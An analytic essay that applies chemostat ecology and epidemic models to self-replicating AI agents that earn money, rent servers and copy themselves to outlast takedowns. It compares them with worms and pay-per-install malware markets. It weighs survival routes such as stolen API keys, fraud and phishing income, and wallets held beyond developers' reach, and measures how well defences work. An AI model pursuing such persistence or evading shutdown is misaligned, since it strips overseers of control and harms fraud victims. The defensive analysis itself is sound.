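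A second resource can be easy to overlook. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* reports an experiment with two kinds of phytoplankton, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, whose break-even levels for phosphorus were nearly equal. Cultures that started with very different mixtures of the two all converged on the same mixture. If phosphorus had been the only resource that mattered, neither would have had an advantage, and their relative numbers should have drifted more or less at random. But the two organisms used different parts of the light spectrum, so they were competing for more than phosphorus.

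So we can't identify the cause of coexistence just by observing it. Hansen and Hubbell's two strains survived together because neither could exclude the other, whereas the mixture of *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis* returned to a particular balance. Starting the same experiment from several different mixtures distinguishes the two explanations.

The rule can also fail when the supply of a single resource fluctuates. A species' R* describes its performance at a steady concentration. If nutrient arrives in large doses, the concentration is high after each dose and low before the next, and different species may grow fastest at different times. *Context-Dependent Competition in a Model Gut Bacterial Community* describes the usual pair as a "gleaner", which grows faster when nutrient is scarce, and an "opportunist", which grows faster when it is abundant.

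The thrifty and fast strains from the earlier example fit this description. Both grow at 0.6 per hour when the concentration is 0.3 grams per litre. The thrifty strain grows faster below that concentration, and the fast strain grows faster above it. When the fast strain is common, it uses up each dose quickly, and the longer lean period helps the thrifty strain. Each dose lasts longer when the thrifty strain is common, which helps the fast strain. If the timing and size of the doses are suitable, each strain can recover when it becomes rare, so neither disappears.

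*Context-Dependent Competition in a Model Gut Bacterial Community* also found that an *E. coli* strain that lost ground to another in rich medium gained ground when food was scarcer, in a mixture of 10 percent rich medium and 90 percent salt solution. The two strains look like a gleaner and an opportunist, but chemical differences in the liquid were also linked to the outcome, so the reversal alone does not establish that their Monod curves cross.

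### Growth from a stored resource

Monod's model assumes that growth responds at once to the nutrient concentration outside the cell, and that every new cell contains the same amount of nutrient. Novick and Szilard found that each new bacterium did use a constant amount of tryptophan when the initial concentration was below ten micrograms per litre, but used more when it was higher. Many algae depart further from the model by storing a nutrient when it is plentiful and living on the store when it becomes scarce.

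Michael Droop studied this in a marine alga that needs vitamin B12. In *Vitamin B12 and Marine Ecology* (1968), he related its growth rate to the amount of vitamin inside each cell, which he called the *cell quota*. In his model,

μ(Q) = μ∞(1 − q/Q)

Q now varies over time. The minimum quota, q, is the amount at which growth stops, and μ∞ is the growth rate a cell would approach if its store became very large. A cell with twice the minimum quota grows at half of μ∞.

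The outside concentration still matters, because it determines how fast a cell refills its store. If U(S) is the rate at which one cell takes up the nutrient, then

dQ/dt = U(S) − μ(Q)Q

The last term is the dilution of the store by growth. When a cell divides, its two daughters share what it held.

Suppose a cell has eight times the minimum quota and can take up no more. It divides into two cells with four times the minimum each, then four with twice the minimum, and finally eight with just enough to stay alive. The stored resource is enough for three rounds of division after the supply stops, although each takes longer than the one before.

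A larger store does not remove the need for a sufficient supply. In a chemostat with a steady flow, growth must again equal D, which fixes the quota at

Q = qμ∞/(μ∞ − D)

To maintain this quota, each cell must take up D·Q of nutrient per unit of time. The break-even level is the outside concentration at which it can do so. If uptake follows a curve shaped like Monod's, steady-state growth does too, with different values for μmax and K. Measurements of steady cultures alone may therefore not distinguish the two models.

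Monod's and Droop's models differ when the supply changes. Suppose cells with eight times the minimum quota and a μ∞ of 1 per day are moved to a chemostat with a dilution rate of 0.5 per day and none of the nutrient in its feed. In Monod's model, growth stops immediately and the population starts to shrink. In Droop's model, the population grows for almost two days and peaks at about 1.5 times its starting size, when the quota has fallen to twice the minimum. It returns to its starting size after 3.9 days, when only a seventh of the cells would remain in Monod's model.

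A biologist who counted cells for the first two days would therefore see the population grow without learning that it had no means of surviving. To detect this, they would have to measure the cells' stores or the nutrient in the feed.

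## Copies bought with earned money

An agent that rents servers depends on income much as bacteria in a chemostat depend on their scarce nutrient. It spends part of that income to keep running and can spend the rest on new copies. Copies are lost when accounts are closed or servers fail, as bacteria are lost in the chemostat's outflow.

### A copy's budget

Suppose a copy earns *r* dollars per day and spends *c* to keep running. Starting another copy costs *k*, which includes the reserve that the new copy begins with. If every copy puts its whole surplus, r − c, towards new copies, it founds (r − c)/k of them per day on average. The per-copy growth rate is then

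g = (r − c)/k − δ

This equation is an original derivation based on the chemostat model, not a published result. Setting g to zero gives the *break-even income*, the least a copy can earn if the population is to replace its losses:

break-even income = c + kδ

The second term works like depreciation. A copy that costs $200 to start and lasts 30 days on average has to set aside $6.67 per day to pay for its replacement.

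Suppose a copy earns r = $30 per day and costs c = $20 per day to run, and a new copy costs k = $200. The surplus of $10 per day pays for a new copy every 20 days. If copies are taken down after 30 days on average, the average copy pays for 1.5 others before its removal, and the population doubles in about 42 days. If they are taken down after 15 days on average, the population halves in about 42 days, even though every copy is profitable. This is because the average copy earns a surplus of $150 before its removal, which is less than the $200 needed to replace it.

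| Average time to takedown | Break-even income per day | R0 at $30 per day | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $23.33 | 3 | doubles in 21 days |
| 30 days | $26.67 | 1.5 | doubles in 42 days |
| 20 days | $30.00 | 1 | no growth |
| 15 days | $33.33 | 0.75 | halves in 42 days |

The equation applies only while income at least covers running costs. When income is lower, births stop and copies draw on their reserves. A copy that earns $15 a day and spends $20 can last 20 days on a reserve of $100. If nothing changes, it then shuts down for lack of money, which adds to the removal rate.

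### Profitable agents and lasting lineages

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI systems that would live on a budget like this. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. It plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces, and needs no ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

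- Operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money, computing or paid services to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues arrange the path to such an agent in four levels, two of which come with a numerical condition.

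| Level | What the agent can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | carries out long tasks on a human sponsor's accounts and computing | none |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | holds its own money and buys its own services | expected revenue covers operating cost |
| 3. Replication-persistent | starts new instances and passes on its keys, policies and memory | spawning outpaces takedown |
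| 4. Fully self-sovereign | also tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | none |

Operating cost covers running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, but not starting another copy. A Level 2 agent can therefore be solvent and still fragile, because shutting down its only server disables it no matter how much money it has. At Level 3, survival depends on the *lineage*, the copies descended from the first agent.

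The two conditions are closely related when copies pay for their own offspring. Qu and colleagues write that an agent can reproduce once its capital exceeds a replication budget, which is *k* in the notation above. If that capital comes only from surplus income, the spawning rate per copy is (r − c)/k, and spawning outpaces takedown when

(r − c)/k > δ, or r > c + kδ

Because kδ is positive, any agent that meets this condition also earns more than its running costs. An agent therefore meets both conditions exactly when its income exceeds the break-even level. In the example with a 30-day average life, an agent that earns between $20 and $26.67 per day meets the Level 2 condition, but its lineage shrinks.

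The conditions again differ if someone else pays. A developer with a large budget could start copies faster than providers remove them, even if none of the copies earned anything. Savings can have the same effect for a while.

Qu and colleagues accept that operating costs may exceed what agents can earn in the near term, but reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. Such an agent can fund itself but may not earn enough to reproduce. Suppose an agent earns $30 on alternate days and switches itself off, at no cost, on the others. Its surplus averages $5 per day, so it can pay its own bills indefinitely. With an average life of 30 days, however, it funds only 0.75 copies before its removal.

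### A shared pool of demand

So far, each copy has earned $30 however many others there were. If they all sell the same service, they will eventually compete for the same customers. Let customers spend M dollars per day in total, split equally among N copies, so that each earns M/N. The population stops growing when M/N equals the break-even income, which gives

N = M/(c + kδ)

With M = $100,000 and a break-even income of $26.67, the population settles at 3,750 copies. Each day they spend $75,000 on running costs and $25,000 on replacing the 125 copies that takedowns remove. If there are more than 3,750 copies, each earns too little to replace itself, and the population falls again.

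More demand, like a richer feed in a chemostat, raises the population without making its members better off in the long run. If customers spend $200,000 per day, there will eventually be 7,500 copies, each earning $26.67 per day.

A single copy can't do enough work to earn $100,000 per day. Suppose it can earn at most $30 per day. A population of 100 copies then doubles every 42 days until it reaches 3,333, which takes about seven months. After that, there is less than $30 of work per day for each copy, and growth slows. The gap between the population and its equilibrium then halves about every five days.

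The earnings limit corresponds to the maximum growth rate in a chemostat. With a takedown every 15 days, the break-even income is $33.33, so a population whose members earn at most $30 dies out however high demand is.

Crawley and Tanaka's main model leaves out this kind of limit. They assume that a successful attempt always adds the same average number of units per existing member, which holds only while computing, credentials and recruitable systems are not scarce. They note that under scarcity this number would have to depend on population size. They count agents that exhaust their computing budgets as losses, but treat the rate of these losses as constant. In a shared market, that rate would rise as the population grew and income per copy fell.

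### The price of computing

The surplus is a small difference between two larger sums, so modest price changes matter. If running costs rise by 10 percent, from $20 to $22, the surplus falls by 20 percent and the doubling time increases from 42 days to 104. Growth stops if running costs rise by about 17 percent, or by 12.5 percent if founding costs rise in proportion.

A growing population could also push up the price of computing power. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a market in which owners of graphics processors advertise spare capacity and agents bid for it with cryptocurrency they have earned. Xu presents this as a closed loop in which agents maintain themselves without human financial help. But when capacity is limited, agents bid against each other. If every thousand copies add $2 to each copy's daily running cost, growth in the example stops at about 1,670 copies, even with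 unlimited work at $30 per day.

This effect would probably be small for a few thousand agents in a worldwide computing market, because everybody else's demand would influence the price much more.

Qu and colleagues expect costs to fall. They cite a reported operating cost of about $1 per hour for the model MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations, or $24 a day, which is close to the $20 in the example. They also warn that some agent frameworks use so much computing that they are expensive to run. Lower costs help a lineage grow only if its pay doesn't fall too, and cheaper computing also lets the lineage's competitors accept lower pay.

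### Savings

A copy's savings resemble the nutrient store in Droop's model of algae. They grow with the copy's income and shrink with its running costs and spending on new copies. The comparison isn't exact, because Droop's basic model has no equivalent of running costs. A cell that has stopped growing keeps its remaining nutrients, whereas an agent has to keep paying for its server even if it makes no copies.

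Savings can let a population grow for a while after its copies stop earning a surplus. Suppose 100 copies each have $800 beyond their reserves when their income falls from $30 to $20 per day, which is too little to produce a surplus. Each can still buy four new copies, and if they all do so at once, the population jumps to 500. If each copy is taken down after 30 days on average, the population is back to 100 after 48 days and continues to decline.

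Savings also help when income is irregular. According to *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012), storing nutrients can help phytoplankton where nutrients and light are rarely available at the same time. An agent may similarly earn most of its money in one week and find cheap servers in another. Qu and colleagues expect agents to keep reserves against uneven income and failures.

But giving each new copy another $100 as a reserve raises the founding cost from $200 to $300. Suppose the reserve prevents enough closures to lengthen a copy's average life from 30 days to 50. At an income of $30 a day, the lineage with the reserve takes 52 days to double, ten more than the original, but its break-even income falls from $26.67 a day to $26.00. It therefore grows more slowly when work is plentiful but wins when the two lineages compete for limited work, like the thrifty strain in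 the chemostat.

If the extra reserve had lengthened the average life to only 40 days, the break-even income would have risen to $27.50, and the cautious lineage would have lost.

### Separate and shared wallets

Agents can transfer money to related copies, whereas bacteria can't send stored tryptophan to their relatives. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies use a single wallet that the developer sets up, or each copy has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.

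The budget equation fits a shared wallet best, because the group can buy a new copy as soon as it has saved enough. Four copies that each save $10 per day have $200 between them after five days, enough to start a fifth copy. With separate wallets, each has only $50 and must wait another 15 days. Without takedowns, a large population doubles every 14 days with a shared wallet and every 20 days with separate wallets.

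Takedowns widen the gap if a copy's savings disappear with it. In the example, a copy with its own wallet must survive for 20 days before it can found anything. With an average life of 30 days, only 51 percent survive that long, and a copy founds an average of 1.06 others in its lifetime, down from 1.5. The population still grows, but it takes about 17 months to double. In general, its growth rate is

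g = 0.69(r − c)/k − δ

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The break-even income rises from $26.67 to $29.62 per day. Copies could recover part of this difference by holding spare keys to each other's wallets, so that the savings outlive their owner.

Qu and colleagues point out that the developer can hinder the agents by withdrawing the money from their shared wallet. If every copy holds the key, anyone who seizes one server may also be able to empty the wallet. A population may survive losing its savings if its members still earn more than they spend, since it can save again. The damage is worse if large bills are due at once or someone keeps taking the income as it arrives.

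The third arrangement works like a tax. If the developer takes a share *x* of the surplus, the break-even income becomes c + kδ/(1 − x). The population stops growing when x reaches 1 − 1/R0, which is one third in the example. In Qu and colleagues' version, a copy pays only when its private balance is above a threshold. If that threshold exceeds the founding cost, the copy can spend its savings on offspring before it owes anything.

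They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. Fully separate wallets give the agents the most protection from interference but make growth slower.

A copy could also avoid the wait by borrowing. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered this for "uploads", simulated human brains that could work for wages and copy themselves. An upload with good enough earning prospects could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson therefore expected early growth to be limited partly by access to loans, as well as by the supply of hardware and how quickly the economy could absorb new workers.

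Loans would speed up the growth of a profitable lineage, but they wouldn't lower its break-even income. A lender who advances $200 to a copy with an average life of 30 days needs $6.67 per day to recover the money, excluding interest, which is again kδ. If the average life is 15 days, the lender needs $13.33 per day, but the copy has only $10 per day to spare.

Xu suggests that agents without assets could use their reputation as collateral, so that a default would damage their record. A damaged record is little use against a copy that no longer exists. Hanson suggests an approach that suits a lineage better, in which lenders could lend to a whole family of copies or refuse anyone whose relatives had deliberately defaulted.

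### Competition from lawful agents

A lineage that providers keep trying to remove would compete with similar agents that companies can run openly, with their providers' permission. If these lawful agents do the same work and have the same costs but face no takedowns, their break-even income is only the running cost of $20 per day, compared with $26.67 for the lineage.

The R* rule therefore favours the lawful agents. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) assumes the same removal rate for every competitor, which isn't true here, but the outcome follows in the same way. Lawful agents multiply as long as each earns more than $20. Once the $100,000 market has more than 3,750 agents, counting both kinds, each earns less than $26.67 and the lineage shrinks. Lawful agents keep multiplying and replace it, until there are 5,000 of them earning $20 each. At that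 income the lineage can't afford any new copies, and takedowns halve it every 21 days.

A head start would not save the lineage. If it already had 3,750 copies when the first lawful agent arrived, that agent would earn $26.67 per day and have $6.67 left over. Each of the lineage's copies would have to spend that $6.67 replacing itself.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion about uploads. An upload that doesn't mind being copied will agree to more copies as long as the copies can expect an acceptable income. If even a few uploaded contract lawyers reason this way, the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of the lawyers still working are copies of the one who accepts the lowest wage.

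He later described the same process to Gizmodo in terms of cost. When people can make the necessary computers quickly, the wage for a job must fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost and whatever extra payoff it takes to attract a second competitor.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument about human workers and artificial general intelligence (AI that could replace people in every kind of work). If firms can add AI workers freely but something else essential stays scarce, each extra worker adds less output, and wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of sustaining labour. The fixed sum M is a crude version of that scarcity.

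These arguments are theoretical, whereas the R* rule has experimental support from microbes and algae. For agents, the conclusion depends on how similar the two groups' costs are and whether the groups compete for the same income.

### Ways the lineage could survive

Stolen computing would make the lineage cheaper to run. Crawley and Tanaka list stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid service, among the ways to run additional agents. If theft cuts the running cost from $20 to $10, the break-even income falls from $26.67 to $16.67, and the lineage can displace the lawful agents. But providers also have more reason to look for stolen accounts. If providers find these accounts twice as fast, the average life of a copy falls to 15 days and the break-even income rises to $23.33, again above $20. Theft lets the lineage displace the lawful agents only if it saves more per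 day than the full cost of replacing lost copies, including the losses that theft causes. It also makes the population depend on a continuing supply of computing to steal.

The lineage could instead earn money that lawful agents don't seek, much as two algae can coexist when different nutrients limit them. Fraud could provide that income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that illegal work pays much better, even if its developer never intended it to break the law. They mention phishing and spam as work that language models already do.

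If victims of fraud lose $20,000 per day to the lineage, that supports 750 copies at a break-even income of $26.67, whatever lawful agents charge for ordinary work. Fraud is also likely to attract attention, and if that shortens the average life to ten days, the break-even income rises to $40 and the number of copies falls to 500. Human criminals could also compete with the lineage by running their own agents, and may be better at protecting them. Even so, fraud is a stronger reply than cheap computing, because the lineage no longer has to match rivals who face no takedowns.

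Profit margins offer the lineage weaker protection. A company may not bother to run an agent that earns $20 per day if it costs $20 per day to run. If lawful operators insist on a profit of $10, they stop expanding when pay falls to $30, and the lineage can survive on less. More generally, the lineage survives if the operators' margin is greater than kδ, which is $6.67 in the example. Some operators may need a margin to recover the cost of training their models. Hanson expected families of uploads to charge well above the cost of one more copy for this reason, and perhaps to limit their own numbers to keep prices up.

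A high margin gives other operators a reason to enter the market and accept a smaller one. It also rewards running copies in secret. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson considers a minimum wage for "ems", his later word for uploads. He argues that if an em costs $10 per year to run and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden ones. Hidden copies with human protectors could compete with the lineage for the same work, so the margin protects the lineage only while few others are willing and able to undercut it.

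Uneven demand could also help a lineage that buys its own copies, just as an uneven nutrient supply can help a species that would lose under a steady one. If the lineage could start copies within minutes, it might do well during short bursts of demand, before companies had time to approve more agents. It would need to earn enough in each burst to survive the low pay that followed.

Regulation could also narrow the difference between the two groups. Qu and colleagues mention economic frictions for fully automated participants as a possible safeguard. A daily fee on every agent would still leave the lineage's break-even income $6.67 a day higher than that of lawful agents. If only lawful agents paid the fee, the lineage would have the lower break-even income once the fee exceeded $6.67.

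## How the persistence threshold differs between the two models

The two models may be more alike than they look. Vulnerable hosts are a resource that a worm uses up as it multiplies, much as bacteria use up their nutrient. If that were all, the critical number of hosts and the break-even income would be the same threshold.

### The same equations

In one case the likeness is exact. Take the SIR model of a worm and let new machines with the flaw enter service at a rate of Λ per day, while a fraction D of the vulnerable ones retire each day. Then

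dV/dt = Λ − DV − βVI

dI/dt = βVI − δI

Here δ covers both the cleanup and the retirement of infected machines, and cleaned machines are immune.

For the chemostat, suppose the nutrient is so scarce that growth is proportional to its concentration, μ(S) = uS. Count the nutrient in portions, each enough for one new bacterium. Then

dS/dt = DF − DS − uSN

dN/dt = uSN − δN

| Term | Worm | Bacteria |
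|---|---|---|
| V or S | vulnerable machines | portions of nutrient in the vessel |
| Λ or DF | flawed machines entering service | portions flowing in |
| DV or DS | vulnerable machines retiring | portions flowing out uneaten |
| βVI or uSN | new infections | portions eaten, each becoming a bacterium |
| δI or δN | infected machines cleaned or retired | bacteria flowing out or dying |

Without a worm, the number of vulnerable machines settles at Λ/D, and a worm can spread only if this number exceeds δ/β. Without bacteria, the nutrient settles at the feed concentration F, and bacteria can grow only if F exceeds δ/u. The critical number of hosts, δ/β, is therefore a break-even level like δ/u, with machines as the nutrient.

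*Chemostats and Epidemics* (Smith and Thieme, 2013) uses a single set of equations for both systems. When several strains compete for the same hosts, the epidemic version needs two extra assumptions: infection with one strain prevents infection with the others, and recovery gives immunity to all of them. Bacteria use up the nutrient they eat, but two worms can infect the same machine unless the first one patches the flaw it used to get in.

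*A general consumer-resource population model*, by Lafferty, DeLeo and colleagues (2015), combines infection and predation in one model. A consumer can be searching, attacking or feeding, and a resource can be susceptible, exposed, being eaten or resistant. From these seven states they derive ten classic models, including the chemostat and the SIR model. They also find that the two rules for contact between hosts, density-dependent and frequency-dependent, are the ends of one curve. If most of a pathogen's searching stages die before they meet a host, infections rise in proportion to the number of hosts. If nearly all the searching stages meet a host, infections depend only on the proportion of hosts that are susceptible. The curve levels off in the same way as Monod's growth law.

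The same equations can behave differently when the rates differ. In a basic chemostat, the outflow removes nutrient and bacteria at the same rate, whereas a worm's victims may clean their machines within a day but keep them in service for years. Suppose 360 flawed machines enter service each day and stay for 1,000 days on average, so that 360,000 are vulnerable when the illustrative worm arrives. If cleaned machines stay immune, the equations have a steady state with only about 350 infected machines, compared with nearly 352,000 if cleaned machines become vulnerable again.

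The worm would probably never reach that steady state. Its first wave infects nearly every machine within hours, and the machines that survive the cleanup are immune. At 360 new machines per day, it takes more than three weeks for the number of vulnerable machines to climb back to 8,300. By then the number of infected machines in the equations is well below one, so the worm has most likely died out, even though its R0 is 43.

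### What money changes

Lafferty and colleagues use switches to distinguish types of consumer. A bacterium in a chemostat can feed many times and doesn't die when a portion of food disappears, whereas a pathogen attacks once and dies with its host. An agent that sells its services is like the bacterium in this respect, because it can lose a customer and find another. A copy of a worm is more like the pathogen, because it is lost when an administrator wipes the machine it occupies.

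Rent looks like a deeper difference, since a bought copy has to keep paying for its server while a worm's victims pay for theirs. But the budget equation can be rearranged:

g = (r − c)/k − δ = r/k − (δ + c/k)

In this form, rent acts as a second removal rate, c/k. In the running example it is 20/200, or 0.1 per day, three times the takedown rate of one copy in 30 per day. The buyer grows like an organism that turns all its income into offspring and loses 13 percent of its numbers every day. It therefore still fits the general model, at least while income covers running costs, but rent accounts for three quarters of its effective losses.

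Other differences concern what money can do that a vulnerable host can't:

- An agent can save money. Algae can store nutrients too, but a worm has no use for half a host.
- Copies can pool their money, which lowers the break-even income from $29.62 to $26.67 per day in the example with separate and shared wallets.
- A dollar from any customer will pay any provider, whereas a worm that exploits a flaw in web servers gains nothing from a million vulnerable phones.

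A provider doesn't have to be vulnerable to sell computing, but it can refuse a sale. Defenders can therefore use identity checks against a buyer, though these checks would have no effect on a worm.

Finally, customers can spend money every day, while a patched machine doesn't become vulnerable again. A worm can persist on a flow of new hosts, as in the equations above, but that flow stops once the manufacturer ships a corrected version. No comparable fix would end people's demand for translation or software.

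### When removal speeds up or slows down

The critical number of hosts, δ/β, is proportional to the removal rate δ, whereas only the kδ term of the break-even income, c + kδ, depends on it. The table starts from the earlier examples, in which an infection lasts one day and a bought copy lasts 30 days.

| Removal rate | Vulnerable hosts the worm needs | Income a bought copy needs per day |
|---|---|---|
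| ten times as high | 83,000 | $86.67 |
| twice as high | 16,600 | $33.33 |
| as in the examples | 8,300 | $26.67 |
| a tenth as high | 830 | $20.67 |
| zero | no minimum | $20.00 |

Doubling the removal rate doubles the number of hosts the worm needs but raises the income a bought copy needs by only a quarter. If removal stops altogether, the worm's threshold disappears, but a bought copy still has to earn $20 per day or it will eventually shut down.

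Takedowns can still work well against buyers, because how far a threshold moves matters less than how close the population already is to it. The buyer earns $30, only 12.5 percent above its break-even income, so doubling the takedown rate makes it die out. The worm has 43 times as many hosts as it needs, so doubling the removal rate barely affects it. In both models, R0 is the factor by which removal must rise to stop growth, which is 1.5 for this buyer and 43 for this worm.

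To compare the other measures fairly, give the worm the same R0 as the buyer, which means about 12,400 vulnerable hosts. Defenders would have to patch a third of them to stop it. The buyer's income would have to fall by only a ninth, because running costs come out of income before any of it can pay for new copies. In general, the fraction of income that defenders must take away is

(1 − c/r)(1 − 1/R0)

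For the worm, defenders must protect a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of hosts. At the same R0, a buyer is always more sensitive to lost income than a worm is to lost hosts, and the difference is greatest when the buyer's margin is thin. An agent that earned $200 per day with the same costs would have an R0 of 27, and defenders would have to take away 87 percent of its income.

The general model has a counterpart to the limit on what one copy can earn. Lafferty and colleagues show that R0 levels off as a resource becomes more abundant, because each consumer can handle only so much of it at a time. If R0 levels off below one, the consumer can't establish itself, however abundant the resource is. Each copy of the illustrative worm is limited to half a million probes a day, which is too high a limit to matter.

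R0 can also mislead when two populations compete. Roy Anderson and Robert May argued in the early 1980s that the pathogen strain with the largest R0 wins, whereas the R* rule predicts that the competitor with the lowest break-even level wins. Smith and Thieme show that these predictions agree if the competitors' growth curves are proportional, as they are for worms that scan the same hosts at random. Otherwise, the break-even level correctly predicts the winner.

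The two predictions can easily conflict when copies pay rent. Suppose a second lineage pays $26 per day to run a copy and $50 to start one, with the same average life of 30 days. At an income of $30 per day, its R0 is 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the original lineage, and it doubles in 15 days instead of 42. But its break-even income is $27.67, which is $1 higher than the original's. When the two lineages fill the market and income falls to $26.67, the faster lineage can no longer replace its losses.

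### What each defence changes

Some defences raise the threshold and others reduce what the population has available. This table applies each defence to the two running examples.

| Defence | Hosts needed / available | Daily income needed / earned |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8,300 / 360,000 | $26.67 / $30 |
| patch half the vulnerable machines | 8,300 / 180,000 | no change |
| take copies down twice as fast | 16,600 / 360,000 | $33.33 / $30 |
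| raise running costs by 20 percent | no change | $30.67 / $30 |
| double the founding cost through identity checks | no change | $33.33 / $30 |
| cut income by 20 percent | no change | $26.67 / $24 |

Every defence except patching makes the buyer's population decline, but none of the defences stops the worm. This difference comes more from the R0 values in the examples than from the models themselves. If the worm had only 12,400 hosts, either patching half of them or doubling the removal rate would end it.

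Identity checks have the same effect on the break-even income as faster takedowns because the founding cost and the removal rate are multiplied together in kδ. But the two measures shrink the population at different speeds. Doubling the takedown rate halves it every 42 days. Doubling the founding cost only slows the replacement of existing copies, so halving takes 83 days. Raising running costs by 20 percent halves the population about every seven months. If a check blocked every purchase, births would stop, and takedowns at the original rate would halve the population every 21 days.

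These figures come from the equations alone. In particular, getting past a real identity check could cost anywhere from a few dollars for a stolen account to more than an agent could ever earn.

The "no change" entries also assume that the worm never pays for a machine and that the buyer's income doesn't depend on vulnerable machines. If the buyer earned money by extorting the owners of hacked servers, patching would reduce its income.

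### Viruses in a chemostat

The models are harder to distinguish when an infection's hosts themselves depend on a resource. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. In a chemostat, for example, phages depend on the bacteria, which depend on the glucose in the feed.

Levin, Stewart and Chao (1977), in *Resource-limited growth, competition, and predation*, modelled predators, their prey and the prey's food supply together. They objected that general predator-prey models, and Campbell's earlier model of bacteria and their viruses, left out the food supply. They compared their own model with cultures of *E. coli* and the virus T2.

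This gives two thresholds, because the feed must contain enough glucose for the bacteria to replace their losses, and there must be enough bacteria for the virus to replace its losses. *Persistence of bacteria and phages in a chemostat* proves this for a more general version of the model. The bacteria persist, and whether the virus also persists depends on its reproduction number in a culture where the bacteria have reached the level they reach without the virus.

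Abedon's *Phage-Bacterial Chemostat Calculator* (2026) lists values from a 1997 experiment by Bohannan and Lenski with *E. coli* and the virus T4. At their dilution rate of 0.2 per hour, the bacteria's break-even glucose level is 0.025 micrograms per millilitre.

An infected bacterium bursts after 36 minutes and releases 80 viruses. Some infected cells leave in the outflow before they burst, so the average is 71 viruses per infected cell. For the viruses to persist, each one needs at least a 1 in 71 chance of infecting a bacterium before it leaves the vessel. That requires about 9,500 bacteria per millilitre, and a feed with 0.044 micrograms of glucose per millilitre to support them.

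| Glucose in feed (micrograms per mL) | Bacteria without the virus (per mL) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | both wash out |
| 0.03 | 2,300 | bacteria persist, virus washes out |
| 0.1 | 37,000 | both persist |
| 0.5 | 237,000 | both persist |

Above the upper threshold, a richer feed does not increase the number of uninfected bacteria at the model's steady state. The virus keeps them at 9,500 per millilitre, and the extra glucose supports more viruses or goes uneaten. With 0.5 micrograms of glucose per millilitre in the feed, about 0.44 remains in the vessel, compared with 0.025 without the virus.

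The same three researchers observed a similar contrast with another virus, T7, in *A Complex Community in a Simple Habitat* (1977). When all the bacteria were sensitive to the virus, glucose was left over. When most were resistant, little free glucose remained, although the virus still persisted. Like patching, resistance protects bacteria from infection, so food again becomes the main limit on their numbers.

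The model is less reliable about what happens above the thresholds. In the 1977 experiments with T2, the estimated values implied swings that would grow until the populations died out, but the bacteria and viruses coexisted stably. Abedon describes a similar failure in the later experiment, where the model predicted that the bacteria would disappear after about 120 hours but the culture lasted the full 600 hours. One possible explanation is that bacteria on the vessel walls were safe from the virus and kept reseeding the liquid, but nobody knows whether this happened.

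The two thresholds also affect each other. Bohannan and Lenski's values for the virus came from bacteria with 600 times as much glucose, and Abedon argues that viruses probably reproduce less well in starved hosts. To fit the data better, he cut the number of viruses per burst and their rate of attachment by a quarter, lengthened the delay before bursting by a third, and added an unexplained loss of free viruses. With these changes, the virus needs about 34,000 bacteria per millilitre to persist, instead of 9,500.

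Removing hosts faster can even help a virus. *Feeding the fever*, a review of how resources affect infection, describes an experiment with a virus grown in human immune cells. A higher dilution rate reduced the number of cells but left more resources for each one, so the remaining cells grew faster. The concentration of virus rose both per cell and in the surrounding liquid.

An infection can also change which host wins the competition for food. In a model by Korytowski and Smith (2014), every virus strain can infect the host with the lowest break-even level, which gives weaker competitors a chance to survive. A worm could likewise help the lineage that lost to lawful agents in the previous section. If the worm destroyed more than one in 30 lawful agents per day and left the lineage alone, the lawful agents' break-even income would be higher than the lineage's.

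Similarly, a worm might infect only agents that pay for their own computing. If it needed 8,300 of them, and each needed $26.67 per day, customers would have to spend at least $221,000 per day before the worm could spread. Higher computing costs would then hinder the worm too, even though it never pays for a server. If customer spending stayed at that level and running costs rose by 10 percent, the market could support only about 7,700 agents, too few for the worm to persist.

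## Pay-per-install markets for infected machines

Criminals who want infected computers can use a *pay-per-install* service instead of infecting the machines themselves. The service charges a fee for each machine that runs the buyer's program. Someone still has to take over every machine, so the trade combines infection with purchase.

### One payment through the chain

The market has three parties. *Clients* want their programs on other people's machines, *affiliates* obtain the machines, and the service buys from affiliates and sells to clients. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) was the first systematic study of how the three deal with each other.

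Suppose a client gives the service a program and pays 15 cents to have it run on one machine in the United States. The service has already given each affiliate a copy of a small program called a downloader, which contains that affiliate's number. Once the downloader is running on a victim's machine, it fetches the client's program, starts it and sends the affiliate's number back to the service. The service owes the affiliate nothing until this happens.

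If a client pays 15 cents for an infected machine and the affiliate's fee is 10 cents, the service keeps 5. If the service sells the same machine to three clients at that price, it collects 45 cents, still pays the affiliate only once, and keeps 35. Caballero and colleagues saw services install several clients' programs on one machine, and saw no attempt to give any client exclusive use.

Some affiliates probably already controlled the machines they were paid for. A botnet operator can install a service's downloader, or those of several rival services, on every machine in the botnet and collect a fee for each installation.

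### The market in 2010 and 2011

Caballero and colleagues infiltrated four services: LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob. They wrote programs that imitated each service's downloader and requested whatever clients were currently distributing. The programs never reported an installation, so that no affiliate would earn a fee from the research. Because prices depended on the victim's country, the researchers routed most requests through connections ending in 15 countries.

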